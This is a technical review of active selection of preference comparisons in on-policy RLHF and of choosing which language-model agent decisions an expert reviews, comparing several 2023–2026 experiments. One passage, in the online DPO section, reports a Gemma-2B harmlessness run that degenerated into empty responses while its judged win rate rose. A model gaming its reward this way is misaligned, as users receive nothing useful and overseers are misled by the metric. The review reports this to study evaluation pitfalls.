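Long tasks are also a problem because XPO's coverability is defined over whole trajectories, and the number of possible trajectories grows rapidly with the length of the task. An agent that moves left or right 20 times has about a million possible trajectories, even though it can visit only 41 positions. A method that learned about positions could combine many of these trajectories, but Xie and colleagues expect methods based on DPO to depend on the number of trajectories. Learning about states instead of trajectories would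 not help a language model, because each state contains the entire text so far and different texts never lead to the same state. With 50 decisions and 10 options each, there are up to 10⁵⁰ trajectories, and the guarantee is useful only if the candidate policies have enough in common to make the coverability far smaller than that.

XPO's proof also requires that the same action in the same state always has the same result. This is true when a model adds a token to a text, but often not when an agent searches the web, runs a program that other people are changing, or waits for a customer's reply. In those cases, a trajectory can turn out well through luck, so comparing two trajectories doesn't reliably show which decisions were better.

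## Two language-model experiments that disagree about active selection

The proofs do not show how much selection helps a real language model with an ordinary label budget. Two experiments from spring 2026 measured this and reached opposite conclusions. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind on fewer than 20,000 selected comparisons and matched a model trained conventionally on 200,000. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in 27 combinations of task, model and judge, and found no consistent gain over random pairs. Both experiments were on-policy, since the current policy generated the candidate responses.

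### Sixteen responses and a hundred predictions

Asghari and colleagues started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained on example answers but not with RLHF. They used 200,000 training prompts about writing, coding, maths, science and other topics, in batches of 64. For each prompt, the algorithm submitted two responses for judgment.

A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored both responses instead of human judges. A program then drew the winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The same reward model also estimated the win rate, which is how often it would prefer the trained model's response to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts.

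The selection rule works as follows:

1. The current policy writes sixteen responses to the prompt, drawing each token from the five likeliest.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs, 100 small networks predict the probability that the judge will prefer one response to the other.
3. The algorithm submits the pair whose predictions have the largest variance.
4. The answer updates the reward model and the 100 networks, and the policy then learns from the reward model.

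This is ensemble disagreement, as in the 2017 experiments, but with a much better ensemble. Each of the 100 members includes a random network that training never changes, so the members start with different predictions and tend to keep them until labels correct them. All the members use the same internal representation of the text, which keeps the extra parameters below 5% of the total. But this also means they can't disagree about differences that the representation doesn't capture.

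Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had already used such an ensemble to choose queries in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, and reported needing far fewer queries as a result. But they trained only a reward model, so their choice of queries could not change what the language model produced next.

In one of the 2026 examples, a prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A judgment between those two is useless, and the selection rule avoids such pairs. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral." If twelve of the sixteen responses say positive and four say neutral, a random pair contains both answers 40% of the time. With only one neutral response, that falls to 12.5%. The selection rule can find a pair with both answers every time.

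A larger pool also helps with rare behaviour. In the corridor example, a pool of 16 runs includes at least one right turn 15% of the time. If the rule picks a run with a right turn whenever there is one, the first informative comparison takes about 7 queries instead of 50.

The improvement can't exceed a factor of eight, though, because sixteen draws are only eight times as many as two. In the two-response example from the proofs, the better response came up once in 268,000 tries, so a pool of sixteen would contain it about once in 17,000 prompts. Selecting from a pool therefore makes better use of responses the policy occasionally produces but doesn't remove the failures of passive exploration.

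The policy learns from responses it has just generated, using a variant of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. This makes the experiment one of the few large tests of selection with an on-policy learner. The policy update also uses the judged pair, so a rare response that the rule selects contributes fully to the update without first having to appear in a random pair.

### How much of the gain comes from selection

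The tenfold saving is relative to offline training, which differs from the full method in much more than the choice of queries. Asghari and colleagues ran two other algorithms that help separate the causes.

| Algorithm | Model that writes the responses | Choice of pair to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Original model | Random |
| Periodic | Retrained model, replaced every 400 batches | Random |
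| Online | Current model, updated after every batch | Random two of sixteen |
| Information-directed | Current model, updated after every batch | Largest variance among sixteen |

All three alternatives did much better than offline training over the full run, and the information-directed algorithm did best. We can learn little about the headline figure from the periodic algorithm, however, because at 20,000 labels it is still the same as the offline algorithm. Its first 400 batches contain 25,600 labels, all on the original model's responses.

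Moving from offline to online changes several things at once. The responses come from the current policy, the reward model keeps learning alongside it, and the policy update includes a correction that prevents collapse. The online algorithm also trains the policy on pairs that nobody judged. For each prompt, it pairs the responses that the reward model rates highest and lowest out of sixteen, and it does the same for a fresh batch of prompts. Each judgment therefore affects many more responses than the two the judge compared.

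The comparison between the online and information-directed algorithms is much cleaner. Apart from the ensemble and the choice of pair, the only difference is that the information-directed algorithm's reward model has a slightly larger final part, and enlarging that part did not help the other algorithms. The curves show a clear advantage for selection, and Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains. But they don't report how many labels the online algorithm needs to match the information-directed one, so we can't tell how much of the tenfold saving comes from selection.

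An earlier experiment, in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), compared a selection method called SEA with online training on random pairs of current responses. SEA needed between a fifth and half as many labels to reach the same win rates. This is only a rough guide, because the task, summarising online posts, was narrower and part of the reduction came from extra training on the ensemble's own predictions.

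### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online algorithms tended to improve for a while and then collapse. One can keep a copy of the policy from before the collapse, or lower the learning rate to delay it, but Asghari and colleagues found that both remedies cost performance. Their solution adds a small positive number ε, the affirmative nudge, to every training signal:

signal for a response = p − 1/2 + ε

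Here p is the reward model's probability that this response beats the other in the pair. A positive signal makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If p is 0.8 for one response and 0.2 for the other, the signals without the nudge are +0.3 and −0.3. With a nudge of ε = 0.05, they become +0.35 and −0.25. The better response still gets the higher signal, but the two signals no longer sum to zero.

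This may help because lowering the probability of a bad response doesn't determine what replaces it. The freed probability can go to any other text, including nonsense that the reward model has never rated. The nudge counteracts this by favouring text that is already likely under the policy. It has this effect because the responses contain only tokens from the five most likely at each point, so the nudge moves probability from all the other tokens to those five. If the algorithm sampled from the policy's full distribution, the nudges would cancel out on average, because a policy can't make all its responses more likely at once.

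The nudge affects any test of a selection rule, even though it is not itself a selection rule. If training collapses halfway through, we can't tell how useful the later labels were, and a comparison of two selection rules partly reflects which run happened to collapse.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would match offline training on 1 billion labels with only 1 million. No run used more than 200,000 labels. The figure comes from fitting a curve to each algorithm's win rate and extending both curves:

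win rate after n labels = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

The fitted number b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Under this formula, the projected saving depends on the ratio between the two algorithms' values of b. For the saving to grow from about 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at 1 million, the ratio has to be about 2.2. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at 1 million labels would be only about 230-fold.

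The formula also assumes that both algorithms would eventually win every comparison. If offline training levelled off below the new method's win rate, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the saving would be infinite. A large multiple can therefore be due as much to a baseline that hardly improves with more data as to a good way of choosing queries. The measured saving of more than 10-fold is much better evidence.

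Even that figure is limited, because the judge that supplied the labels also determined the win rate, and the paper reports no separate test of whether the model kept its general abilities. Asghari and colleagues developed all four algorithms by trial and error, and deliberately left out some of the detail needed to reproduce them. The prompts come from an internal Google collection, so an outside team could test the idea only with different prompts.

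### Random pairs in online DPO

Oh and colleagues tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the models for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following on prompts from two public datasets, using online DPO with no separate reward model. Each run made 625 updates, with 64 comparisons per update, and used every comparison four times, so it needed about 10,000 labels.

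The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to three sizes of GPT-5, and included the stronger Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver. As in the Google experiment, the same judge labelled the training pairs and determined the win rate, which here compared the trained model with the model before DPO. But Oh and colleagues also measured how training changed the model's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

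Their selection rule comes from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) and has two stages:

1. It estimates the entropy of the policy's responses to each prompt and keeps the prompts with the highest entropy.
2. Among the pairs of responses to those prompts, it picks the ones with the largest difference in DPO's implied reward.

The table gives seven of the 27 results, each an average of three runs. The last two columns show the change in benchmark accuracy in percentage points.

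| Task and model | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.56 | −0.36 |
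| Helpfulness, Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.56 | −0.58 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

Random choice had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with GPT-5 judges. In some of those six, the gap was far larger than the variation between runs. With GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B trained with active selection ended up no better than the model it started from.

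Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and updating, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. The extra computing time saved no human judgments in this experiment. A few more minutes per cycle would be worthwhile if they saved many judgments, because most of a project's budget may go to human raters.

Gemma-2B is the main exception. In harmlessness training with Beaver or DeBERTa as the judge, random selection led to a large average loss of general ability, while active selection prevented it. But the runs with random selection were very uneven. With Beaver, their mean change of −9.55 points and standard deviation of 15.90 are consistent with two runs that lost almost nothing and one that lost about 28 points. Oh and colleagues therefore suggest that active selection may reduce variance in fragile training rather than make it more efficient.

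This benefit is uncertain too. If one in three runs with random selection collapses, three runs will all avoid collapse 30% of the time by luck. Active selection also protected Llama-3.2-3B in harmlessness training with DeBERTa, but in instruction training with the same judge, the active runs lost 9 points while the random runs gained 1. Of all 27 combinations, six lost more than 9 points on average with random selection, compared with three with active selection.

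The collapses also show that win rates can be misleading. In one harmlessness run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, responses initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The win rate still rose from 50% to over 70%. An empty response is harmless, and the judge evidently preferred it to many of the original model's answers. The Google experiment measured success by win rate alone, although its published sample responses are coherent.

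### Which differences could explain the results

Both experiments compare active selection with random pairs of the current policy's own responses. Otherwise they have little in common.

| | Google DeepMind experiment | Online DPO experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 9 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion |
| What the rule selects | One pair for every prompt | Prompts, then pairs |
| Measure used | Variance of 100 predictions | Entropy, then implied reward difference |
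| Separate reward model | Yes | No |
| Policy training | REINFORCE variant with nudge | DPO |
| Labels per run | Up to 200,000 | About 10,000 |
| Judge | Reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Three open reward models and three GPT-5 models |
| Test of general ability | None reported | Seven benchmarks |

Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the strength of modern pretrained models, which they argue need only slight steering and produce responses varied enough that almost any pair is useful. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Google model was larger than any of theirs and still benefited from selection. The difference in the number of labels doesn't explain much either, because the Google method had already reached its tenfold saving with 20,000 labels, only twice as many as in the DPO runs.

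The selection rules are a more likely cause, because they favour nearly opposite kinds of pairs. A large implied reward difference means the model is confident about which response is better, and the 2024 paper calls this a measure of certainty. Suppose all 100 networks predict that the judge will prefer response A to response B with 95% probability. The variance is zero, so the Google rule would not select the pair. A policy with the same confidence would have a large implied difference, so the DPO rule would favour the pair. If half the networks instead predict 10% and the other half 90%, the variance is very high and the Google rule would favour the pair. The average prediction is 50%, so the implied difference is probably small and the DPO rule would not select the pair.

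Confident pairs are useful mainly when the model is wrong. DPO scales each update by

1 / (1 + exp(m))

where m is the implied reward of the winner minus that of the loser. An evenly matched pair has a weight of 0.5. If the model confidently favours one response by 3, the weight is 0.95 when the judge disagrees and 0.05 when the judge agrees. With a judge who agrees 80% of the time, the average is 0.23, less than half the weight of an evenly matched pair. At the start of DPO, all the implied differences are zero, so the rule has no basis for choosing pairs at all.

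Selecting prompts by entropy causes a different problem. The formula adds up the uncertainty of every token, so prompts with long answers score highest. A 200-token story with one unit of uncertainty per token scores 200. The one-word sentiment question scores only about 0.7 even when the policy is evenly split between positive and neutral, although a single judgment would settle it. Entropy also measures variety in what the policy writes rather than epistemic uncertainty about what people prefer, so it can be high simply because there are many good ways to begin a story. Because the rule repeatedly discards low-entropy prompts, the model trains on a narrower range of tasks than it would with random selection.

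Liu and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation because it tested both kinds of rule with DPO. It used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model as the judge. The entropy-and-margin rule clearly saved labels at the smallest size, but its advantage shrank as the models grew, and at 6.9 billion parameters it performed about as well as random choice. SEA, which selects pairs with an ensemble, stayed ahead at every size. In an ablation with the smallest model, ensemble selection helped even without the extra training on the ensemble's predictions. The weak result in the DPO experiment therefore seems to come more from its selection rule than from DPO itself.

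But the learning method probably also matters. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model, and the best version they found was not competitive. A reward model can use one informative comparison to score many unjudged responses, whereas DPO learns only from the judged pair.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found direct evidence that reward models and DPO policies benefit from different pairs. They collected responses from 30 language models, used another model as the judge, and trained both kinds of learner on the selected pairs. The table shows improvement over the starting model, measured on a reward-model benchmark for the reward models and by the average of four benchmarks for the policies.

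| Choice of pair | Reward model | DPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Most uncertain | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | +0.339 | +0.120 |

The most uncertain pairs were about as good as random ones for training the reward model. The difference was below 0.02, which Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. For DPO, the most uncertain pairs were clearly worse than random ones, and pairs with a large gap in quality worked much better, probably because they give a less noisy signal about what to imitate and avoid.

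The Google algorithm benefits from both kinds of pair. It sends uncertain pairs to the judge to improve the reward model, and trains the policy partly on the responses that the reward model rates highest and lowest. A method without a reward model has to use the same pairs for both purposes.

However, preferring large gaps doesn't guarantee success, because the rule that Oh and colleagues tested also favours large gaps by its own measure. The 30 models in the other experiment differed greatly in size and ability, so their responses probably differed more in quality than several attempts by one policy. An implied reward from a partly trained policy may also be a poor measure of quality. None of the 30 models was the policy being trained, so the experiment can't show how selection changes what a policy writes next.

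Better rules for DPO do seem possible. Han and Goyal (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive matching upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO policy is from the best one, given the choice of pairs. In their experiments, selection rules based on these bounds needed fewer labels than common heuristics. Liu and colleagues also found a better way to use an ensemble than picking the most uncertain pair outright. They chose one response with a high reward according to a randomly chosen ensemble member, then paired it with the response whose comparison with it was most uncertain. The final policy improved faster with this method, which is closer to selecting by value of information because it concentrates the questions on responses that might be good enough to use.

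### A test that would separate the explanations

The simplest step would be for Asghari and colleagues to publish how many labels their online algorithm needs with random pairs to match the version with information-directed selection. That would show how much selection contributed in their setting, but not why the DPO experiment got a different result.

For that, someone would have to test both learners, online DPO and the Google algorithm with its reward model and nudge, with each of three selection rules: random choice, ensemble variance, and entropy with reward margin. All six combinations would need the same starting model, prompts, judge and number of labels. The DPO runs could use an ensemble only to choose pairs, as SEA did in its ablation.

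If ensemble variance beats random choice with both learners, the selection rule is the main cause of the disagreement. If it helps only with the Google algorithm, the reward model or the nudge is probably responsible, and more DPO runs with the nudge added could help tell them apart. If it helps with neither, the Google result must depend on something else, such as its prompts or its judge. Running the entropy-and-margin rule with and without its choice of prompts would show which of its two stages does the harm.

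Three runs per combination would not be enough. If a method collapses in a third of its runs, three runs will all avoid collapse 30% of the time, compared with 1.7% for ten runs. The test would also need the benchmarks that Oh and colleagues used, and human raters for at least part of the labelling and the final evaluation, because the judge in both experiments, unlike a person, applied a fixed standard, never got tired and answered any question.

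### Choosing which judged responses to train on

Selection can also happen after responses have been judged. Gong and colleagues' method, InfOES, filters responses that a reward model has already scored, removing those likely to push the policy in the wrong direction. It selects training experiences rather than human queries, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed to train the reward model. It is still relevant because it estimates each sample's effect on an on-policy learner.

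In each round, InfOES does the following:

1. The current policy answers eight validation prompts that represent the aim, such as harmlessness. The method calculates the change in the policy's weights that would make better-than-average answers to them more likely.
2. The policy writes responses to the training prompts, and the reward model scores them.
3. For each response, the method calculates the change in the weights that training on it would cause, and compares the two changes.
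4. It discards the 15% of responses with the lowest influence and trains on the rest with PPO or a similar algorithm.

The comparison in step 3 is a dot product:

influence of z = η × (g_val · g_z)

Here η is the learning rate, g_val is the change that would help on the validation prompts, and g_z is the change that training on response z would cause. If g_val is (2, 1), training on a response with g_z = (1, 0.5) helps because the dot product of g_val and g_z is 2.5. Training on a response with g_z = (−1, 1) does harm because the dot product is −1.

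Gong and colleagues tested whether the estimate predicts real effects by training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on only a quarter of its responses in each round. The final reward was −1.76 with the most influential quarter, −2.04 with a random quarter, and −4.49 with the least influential quarter. The last is worse than the untrained model's −3.08, so some on-policy experience is harmful, at least for one particular aim.

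Harmful samples fell into two groups. Some were unrelated to the training goal, such as a maths problem during harmlessness training. Others had the wrong score. For example, one prompt asked how to humiliate someone with a joke, and the policy responded with advice about kindness and respect. The reward model gave this response a low score, so training on it would have discouraged a good answer.

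With its usual 15% cut, InfOES matched the best performance of standard training in about 20% fewer steps. Each round took about 8% more computation, but one PPO run that would have taken 414 minutes still finished in 367. The gains were largest when the prompts came from several unrelated sources, where the harmlessness reward after PPO rose from 2.41 to 2.92 for TinyLlama and from 3.12 to 3.58 for a 7-billion-parameter model. On more uniform data, the gains were small and occasionally absent.

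The validation prompts determine what counts as helpful. Replacing a quarter of them with unrelated prompts lowered the TinyLlama reward from 2.92 to 2.60. Replacing half lowered it to 2.36, slightly below the reward from training without any selection.

InfOES can't choose human queries as it stands, because it needs a score for each response before it can calculate the influence. For a simple policy gradient, the formula separates into a part that depends on the score and a part that doesn't:

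influence of z = η × advantage(z) × (g_val · ∇log π(z))

A person's judgment of z would help establish the advantage, but the last factor does not require one. If that factor is 0.5, correcting the advantage from −1 to +1 changes the influence from −0.5η to +0.5η. If it is 0.01, the same correction makes almost no difference to the next update. Multiplying the size of this factor by the uncertainty about the advantage would give a score for ranking unjudged responses for human review. This score would estimate the effect on the policy more directly than ensemble variance does.

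Gong and colleagues did not test such a rule, and it would have two weaknesses. The direction g_val relies on the reward model's scores for the validation answers, so errors in those scores could make the rule miss the responses that most need a human judgment. The estimate also covers only one update, so it would miss the value of a label that changes the next update very little but leads the policy towards better responses many updates later.

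## Choosing which decisions of a language-model agent an expert reviews

In the experiments with response pairs, a judge compared two complete answers. A language-model agent, by contrast, runs a command or searches the web, reads what comes back and decides what to do next, often dozens of times. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) covers 2,518 runs, which averaged 28 steps on a benchmark of software repairs and 33 on one of command-line tasks. The longest run took 200 steps.

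Most of these steps make almost no difference to the outcome. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this with a web-search agent on 70 questions. At each of 294 states, they resampled the agent's next action, let it finish the run with its most likely choices, and recorded how much the final reward varied. At over half the states, the choice of action had almost no effect. At about 10% of all the states, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4, which for a reward of 0 or 1 means a success rate between 20% and 80%. A reviewer who picked states at random would have to check about ten, on average, to find one of these.

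The consequences of a decision also come late. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) describes a task where the agent must focus on a living thing and then move it to an orange box in the kitchen, so the value of an early action depends on what the agent does later. A reviewer can't judge a step from that step alone, but reading whole runs is slow. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), four researchers experienced with such agents located the errors in failed searches, and even they started from likely places proposed by a language model. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) notes that the cost of human evaluation has led many researchers to use language models as judges instead.

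Researchers use similar scores to choose which steps an expert judges, which get advice during a task, and which get extra training. A score that works well for one purpose may not work for another, since a step can be worth training on even if no one needs to judge it.

### Convincing wrong solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of a model's solutions to maths problems as positive, negative or neutral, then used the labels to train a reward model to predict whether each step is correct. At first, people judged several alternatives for every step, but they spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. The team then switched to showing them complete solutions that reached a wrong final answer but were rated highly by the current reward model. Each of these solutions had to contain at least one wrong step that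 the reward model had missed.

The reward model's score for a solution is the product of its predicted probabilities that each step is correct. A solution with ten steps at 99% each scores about 90%. A solution with nine steps at 99% and one at 50% scores about 46%, so the rule ranks it lower for review. The rule can therefore find mistakes that the reward model confidently scores as correct, which a rule based on entropy would miss.

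People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Repeating this with randomly chosen solutions would have been too expensive, so Lightman and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the benefit of selecting which solutions to label, with their large reward model replacing the human labellers. A small reward model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Four-fifths of the solutions selected were the wrong ones it rated most convincing, and the rest were the highest-rated of the remaining solutions. The team then measured how often the resulting reward models picked a correct solution out of 500. They estimated from the slopes of lines fitted to the results that selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random choice.

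They also tried retraining the selecting model on all the labels collected so far, but the process was unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the final reward models were no better. When collecting human labels, they had retrained the selecting model between ten rounds, but they couldn't afford to test whether that helped. The instability arose even though the model that wrote the solutions never changed, since the project involved no RL. This is worrying for on-policy learning, where the selection has to keep up with a changing policy.

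The rule also needs an answer key, which most tasks that depend on human judgment don't have. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) selects solutions without an answer key by choosing those on which an ensemble is uncertain, but a language model then labels them.

### Finding decisions that change the result

Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SYNACT*, distinguish slips, which an agent can repair by trying again, from gaps in its knowledge, which it can't. Their method, SynAct, looks for decisions where an expert could fill such a gap:

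1. The agent attempts each training task eight times, with some randomness in its choices.
2. SynAct groups runs that reached the same state and compares the actions they took next. It ignores any action that fewer than two runs took.
3. It scores each decision by how much the action reveals about the final result, and keeps the highest-scoring decision from each task.
4. An expert reads the selected decisions together and writes a rule of two to four lines, plus a description of the mistake it should prevent.

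The score in step 3 is the mutual information between the action A and the final result O:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

H(O) is the entropy of the final results, in bits. H(O | A) is the average entropy that remains once we know which action the agent took. Suppose eight runs of a database task reach the same state, and four take each of two actions. If one action always leads to success and the other always to the same failure, the two results are equally likely until we know the action, which determines the result. The score is then H(O) − H(O | A) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If all eight runs end with the same correct query, H(O) is 0, so the score is 0.

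In the table, P and Q are correct final queries, and X and Y are wrong ones. Each letter is one run.

| After action 1 | After action 2 | Action entropy | Information about success | SynAct's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPPP | XXXX | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPPP | PPPP | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| PPPX | PXXX | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| XXXX | YYYY | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PPPP | QQQQ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Action entropy is the same in every row because it ignores what happens next. The fourth row shows why SynAct uses the final result instead of success. When every run fails, success can't distinguish between decisions, but the runs may still fail in different ways. In one setting, 20 of the 49 selected decisions came from tasks where every run failed.

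The score measures whether a decision changes the result, but not whether the change is worth anything. The decision in the last row gets the maximum score although both actions succeed, so an expert's correction couldn't improve the result. This happened in practice when SynAct selected a choice between two successful ways to craft lime dye.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with eight runs, a decision scores at least 0.81 bits if different actions never lead to the same result, and 0 if it always leads to a single result. Most decisions fall between these cases, and chance affects their scores. When two results are equally likely whatever the action, the score still averages 0.12 bits. SynAct therefore uses the scores only to rank decisions.

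The theory also requires the result to depend on where the run ended, not just repeat the action. The tests don't clearly meet this condition, because SynAct takes the result from the agent's commands, such as its final database query. If the decision is which final query to send, two wordings of the same query count as different results, so the score reduces to action entropy.

Rare actions are another problem. An action that the agent takes half the time has a 96.5% chance of appearing at least twice in eight runs, but one that it takes a tenth of the time has only a 19% chance. The right turn in the corridor example, which the agent takes in 1% of runs, has a 0.3% chance. If all eight runs make the same mistake, there is no other action to compare it with.

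Late decisions are hard to score too. In practice, SynAct treats two runs as in the same state only if they have taken the same actions in the same order. If eight runs split in half at each of two decisions, each group is left with two runs, which is too few to score a third decision.

### What the expert's advice achieved

The tests covered 16 settings, with each of four models (3 to 32 billion parameters) tested on four benchmarks: database queries, crafting items in a text game, shell commands, and customer service for a shop. Claude Opus 4.6 took the place of the human expert. In each of up to ten rounds, a single call gave it at most one decision from each of up to 50 training tasks.

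The four baselines used the same expert to turn whole runs into general advice. ACE builds a playbook of tactics, ReasoningBank stores lessons and retrieves the relevant ones, and AWM extracts workflows from successful runs. The fourth baseline repeats AWM for ten rounds. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that the largest model, Qwen3-32B, solved.

| Benchmark | No advice | Best of four baselines | SynAct, one round | SynAct, best round |
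|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 66.8 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 69.6 |
| Crafting | 46.6 | 56.9 | 58.0 | 67.2 |
| Shell commands | 32.1 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 48.3 |
| Customer service | 27.4 | 31.3 | 37.7 | 42.6 |

SynAct improved on the unaided agent in all 16 settings, by an average of 8.3 percentage points after one round. Choosing the best of the ten rounds raises the average to 11.7, but that figure is optimistic because the choice relies on the test scores. No baseline gained more than 1 point on average. One round of SynAct used about 10,000 expert tokens, compared with 150,000 for ReasoningBank and 200,000 for ACE, but the agent itself processed about eight times as many tokens.

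Some of the advantage comes from how SynAct applies the advice. The agent first attempts each test task without the rule. If the benchmark's checker marks the attempt as a failure, the agent's model checks whether the failure fits the expert's description of the mistake. If it does, the agent tries again with the rule, and a success on either attempt counts. The rule therefore can't turn a success into a failure, but this procedure needs a way to recognise failure at test time. When Liu and colleagues applied the advice from ACE and AWM in the same way, ACE gained 4.6 points and AWM 5.0 across 12 settings, compared with 8.2 for SynAct.

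The evidence on whether the choice of decisions matters is mixed. In an early comparison over eight settings, with everything else held fixed, selecting decisions by SynAct's score produced a gain of 12.5 points, against 8.2 for random selection and 6.8 for selection by action entropy. But under the final test procedure, with one round in all 16 settings, four selection rules, including random choice, produced statistically indistinguishable gains of between 6.6 and 7.6 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that when one kind of mistake dominates a benchmark, any selection is likely to include examples from which the expert can identify it. Such repetition would also explain why reviewing only the top tenth of the ranked decisions was enough for a gain of 7.1 points in a separate test.

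Selection could matter more when the expert advises on one task at a time, because there are no other examples to make up for a bad choice. In the customer-service benchmark, SynAct and a rule based on action entropy consulted the expert on the same 138 cases across three models, but at different steps. The agents solved 24 of these cases when SynAct chose the step and 14 when the entropy rule did. This is the best evidence for the score, though the numbers are small. Over all 16 settings, plain SynAct solved more tasks than the entropy rule in seven, fewer in eight, and the same number in one. The reported lead over other methods in 15 settings also counts results from a version of SynAct that used the learned rule.

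No human expert took part. The decisions in one round filled about 27,000 characters, which a person could read in minutes, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether a person would write the same rule. When the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the rules, the average gain on the tasks where the agent used them fell from 8.8 to 4.9 points. The expert saw which runs had succeeded, so only the selection of decisions worked without labels. The score shows association, not causation, and the team didn't measure how well it works in unpredictable environments.

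### Changing the instructions or changing the weights

SynAct never updates the agent's weights, and the expert's advice reaches the agent only as text in its prompt. From the second round on, the agent gathers new runs with the current rule in its prompt, so the advice affects which decisions come up next. The queries are therefore on-policy, although there is no policy-gradient update. The agent can follow a new rule on its next run, whereas PPO has to wait for rare actions to come up, so SynAct's results can't show which labels would help PPO most. The choice of decisions might matter more for PPO, because a network's weights can absorb many specific corrections that wouldn't fit in a four-line rule.

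Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, use an expert model's advice to change the weights. Their method starts from the agent's failed runs:

1. At each step, the expert model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternative actions.
2. The same model scores the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step is a candidate if the agent's action scores low and an alternative scores high.
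3. The method replaces the agent's action with the alternative and lets the agent finish the run by itself.
4. If the run now succeeds, DPO trains the agent to prefer the alternative in that state.

Step 3 changes the decision and observes the result, which is stronger evidence than SynAct's comparison of runs that happened to differ, although one success can still be luck. On 103 research questions, this training raised the accuracy of an agent with 8 billion parameters to 49.5%, a relative gain of 37%. The expert model had to propose alternatives at every step, which would be far too much work for a person. The 16% of steps that Li and colleagues report as needing supervision are only the steps the method trains on.

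The training data are also only partly on-policy, because the states come from the agent's own runs but the expert supplies the preferred actions. This can be useful, since DPO can learn directly from actions the agent almost never takes.

An older method, DAgger, has a teacher say what to do in the states the student visits, then trains the student on the answers. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that a version of DAgger beat both ordinary fine-tuning and a standard on-policy RL method on software tasks. But *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that correcting every step suits agents badly, because many actions can be judged right or wrong only later. Its method looks for the first error instead.

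### Deciding when to ask for advice

An agent can also ask for help before it acts. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) trains an agent to decide when to consult a human expert during a task. Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, study the same decision with a critic model instead of a human expert.

Their method, SAG, works in environments that list the permitted actions at each step. It calls the critic if

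normalized entropy + (1 if the top two actions are nearly tied, otherwise 0) > τ

The normalized entropy ranges from 0, when the agent is certain, to 1, when all actions are equally likely. With probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, it is 0.12. With 49%, 48%, 2% and 1%, it is 0.60, and the near-tie adds 1, for a total of 1.60. The team's sensitivity test used thresholds from 0.30 to 0.45, so a near-tie always triggered a call.

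Park and colleagues derive this rule from the value of information. If the critic corrects a wrong action with probability ρ, and a correction improves the chance of success by γ on average, advice that costs c is worth having when

probability that the agent is wrong > c / (ρ × γ)

For example, if the critic corrects half of all errors, each correction adds 20 percentage points, and the penalty for a call is equivalent to 2 points, the agent should call the critic when its chance of being wrong exceeds 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 20%. SAG can't observe that chance, so it uses the agent's uncertainty instead. It also treats ρ and γ as constant. The agent will therefore call the critic when its uncertainty is high because two routes are equally good, but not when it is confident in a wrong choice.

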